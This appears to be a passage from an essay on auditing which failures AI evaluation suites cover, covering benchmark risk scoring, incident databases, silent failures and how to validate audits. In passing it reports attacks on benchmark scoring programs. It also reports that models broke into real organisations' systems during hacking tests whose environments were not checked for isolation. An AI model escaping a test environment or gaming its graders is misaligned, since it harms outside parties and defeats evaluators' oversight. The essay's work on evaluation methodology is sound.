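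BenchRisk discloses that one of its authors also worked on AILuminate. AILuminate may well deserve first place, since it was designed for practical decisions and keeps its grading model secret. But the list of precautions was based on what the 26 benchmarks did, so a benchmark with many unusual precautions would have been scored partly on items taken from its own design.

The scores also depend on who assigns them. When five of the researchers separately scored BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 precautions. McGregor and colleagues plan to let benchmark authors score their own work without providing evidence, because the authors know it best. Readers would then have to trust the authors' scores. BenchJack's attacks on scoring programs don't require that trust.

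### Failures missing from the list

The main objection to coverage audits is that a suite could cover every failure on the audit's list and still miss the most important one, because nobody listed it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) makes a similar point about all testing before release, which checks for anticipated failures under controlled conditions, while real use may produce others.

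Of the 26 benchmarks in BenchRisk, 23 added something to its lists of failure modes and precautions. The other three had problems too, such as poorly calibrated simulators, but the researchers left these out of scope. A 27th benchmark would probably have added more. If every new source adds rows to a developer's own list, that list is far from complete. A lack of new rows is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because a team that keeps consulting similar sources will stop finding new rows early.

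A pre-mortem can also add rows for worries that staff have kept to themselves, and a hazard analysis can add rows for failures that arise between components. Incident records are another source. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, notes that risk lists derived from regulations or theory may miss failures that occur in practice, and that several researchers have built their lists from incident databases instead. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects failures of AI agents and requires details of how each one happened, which makes it easier to turn an incident into a row. Like the hospital's incident reports, these databases leave out failures that nobody noticed.

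This reply to the objection is good but incomplete. It makes the audit a way of organising what other methods find, so the audit has the same blind spots as those methods, such as the shared belief that Anthropic's hacking tests were offline.

Once a row is on the list, the developer should keep it there even if no metric exists. Under NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, organisations should document the risks they will not or cannot measure. Yu and colleagues want every benchmark to come with a statement of the risks it leaves out, and found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks had an explicit one.

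*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) separates failures that an available but unused metric would show from those that no available signal can show. The distinction affects what to do next. The electronics shop could start comparing promised refunds with actual payments now, but it can't learn from its own records whether a customer followed dangerous advice about a battery. To address that failure, it would have to contact customers or forbid the agent to give such advice.

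### Whether an audit has predicted an incident

None of these audits compares its empty rows with later incidents. Li and colleagues list the same weakness for agent benchmarks in general, whose results nobody has validated against incidents in real use. McGregor and colleagues did a preliminary check on a related question, whether benchmarks with high longevity scores stayed difficult for longer. The one benchmark with a high score did, but they had only seven benchmarks and drew no conclusion.

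Bajaj studied 36 public incidents and found that 53% were silent, meaning that people discovered them only weeks or months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. This suggests that blind spots are common among failures that become public. The figure isn't a reliable estimate of their share of all failures, because the sample comes from sources such as court documents and company post-mortems, and one of the six classes of failure counts as silent by definition. It also doesn't show whether auditing the monitoring beforehand would have helped, because nobody had done so.

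In August 2025, *Bench-2-CoP* reported hardly any benchmark questions on hacking or autonomy. In 2026, models from several developers broke into real organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. The developers were already measuring that ability, so the paper's finding should not be counted as a prediction of the break-ins. Anthropic lacked a check on whether the test environment was closed, and the EU's list has no category for that.

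A developer could test its audits with records it already keeps. It would date and lock an audit, wait a year, and ask someone who did not work on it to match each later incident to a row. Suppose the audit has 40 rows, ten of them empty, and 12 failures reach users before anyone in the company notices. Six fall in the empty rows, three fall in the other 30, and three fit no row. Empty rows would have produced failures at six times the rate of filled ones (0.6 per row against 0.1), which would be good evidence that the audit had identified real gaps. The three failures that fit no row would suggest that the list had left out about a quarter of what went wrong.

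If staff added metrics for the empty rows during the year, they would spoil this test. The developer would then also have to count the failures that the new metrics caught, and keep the original suite running unchanged to check whether it missed them.
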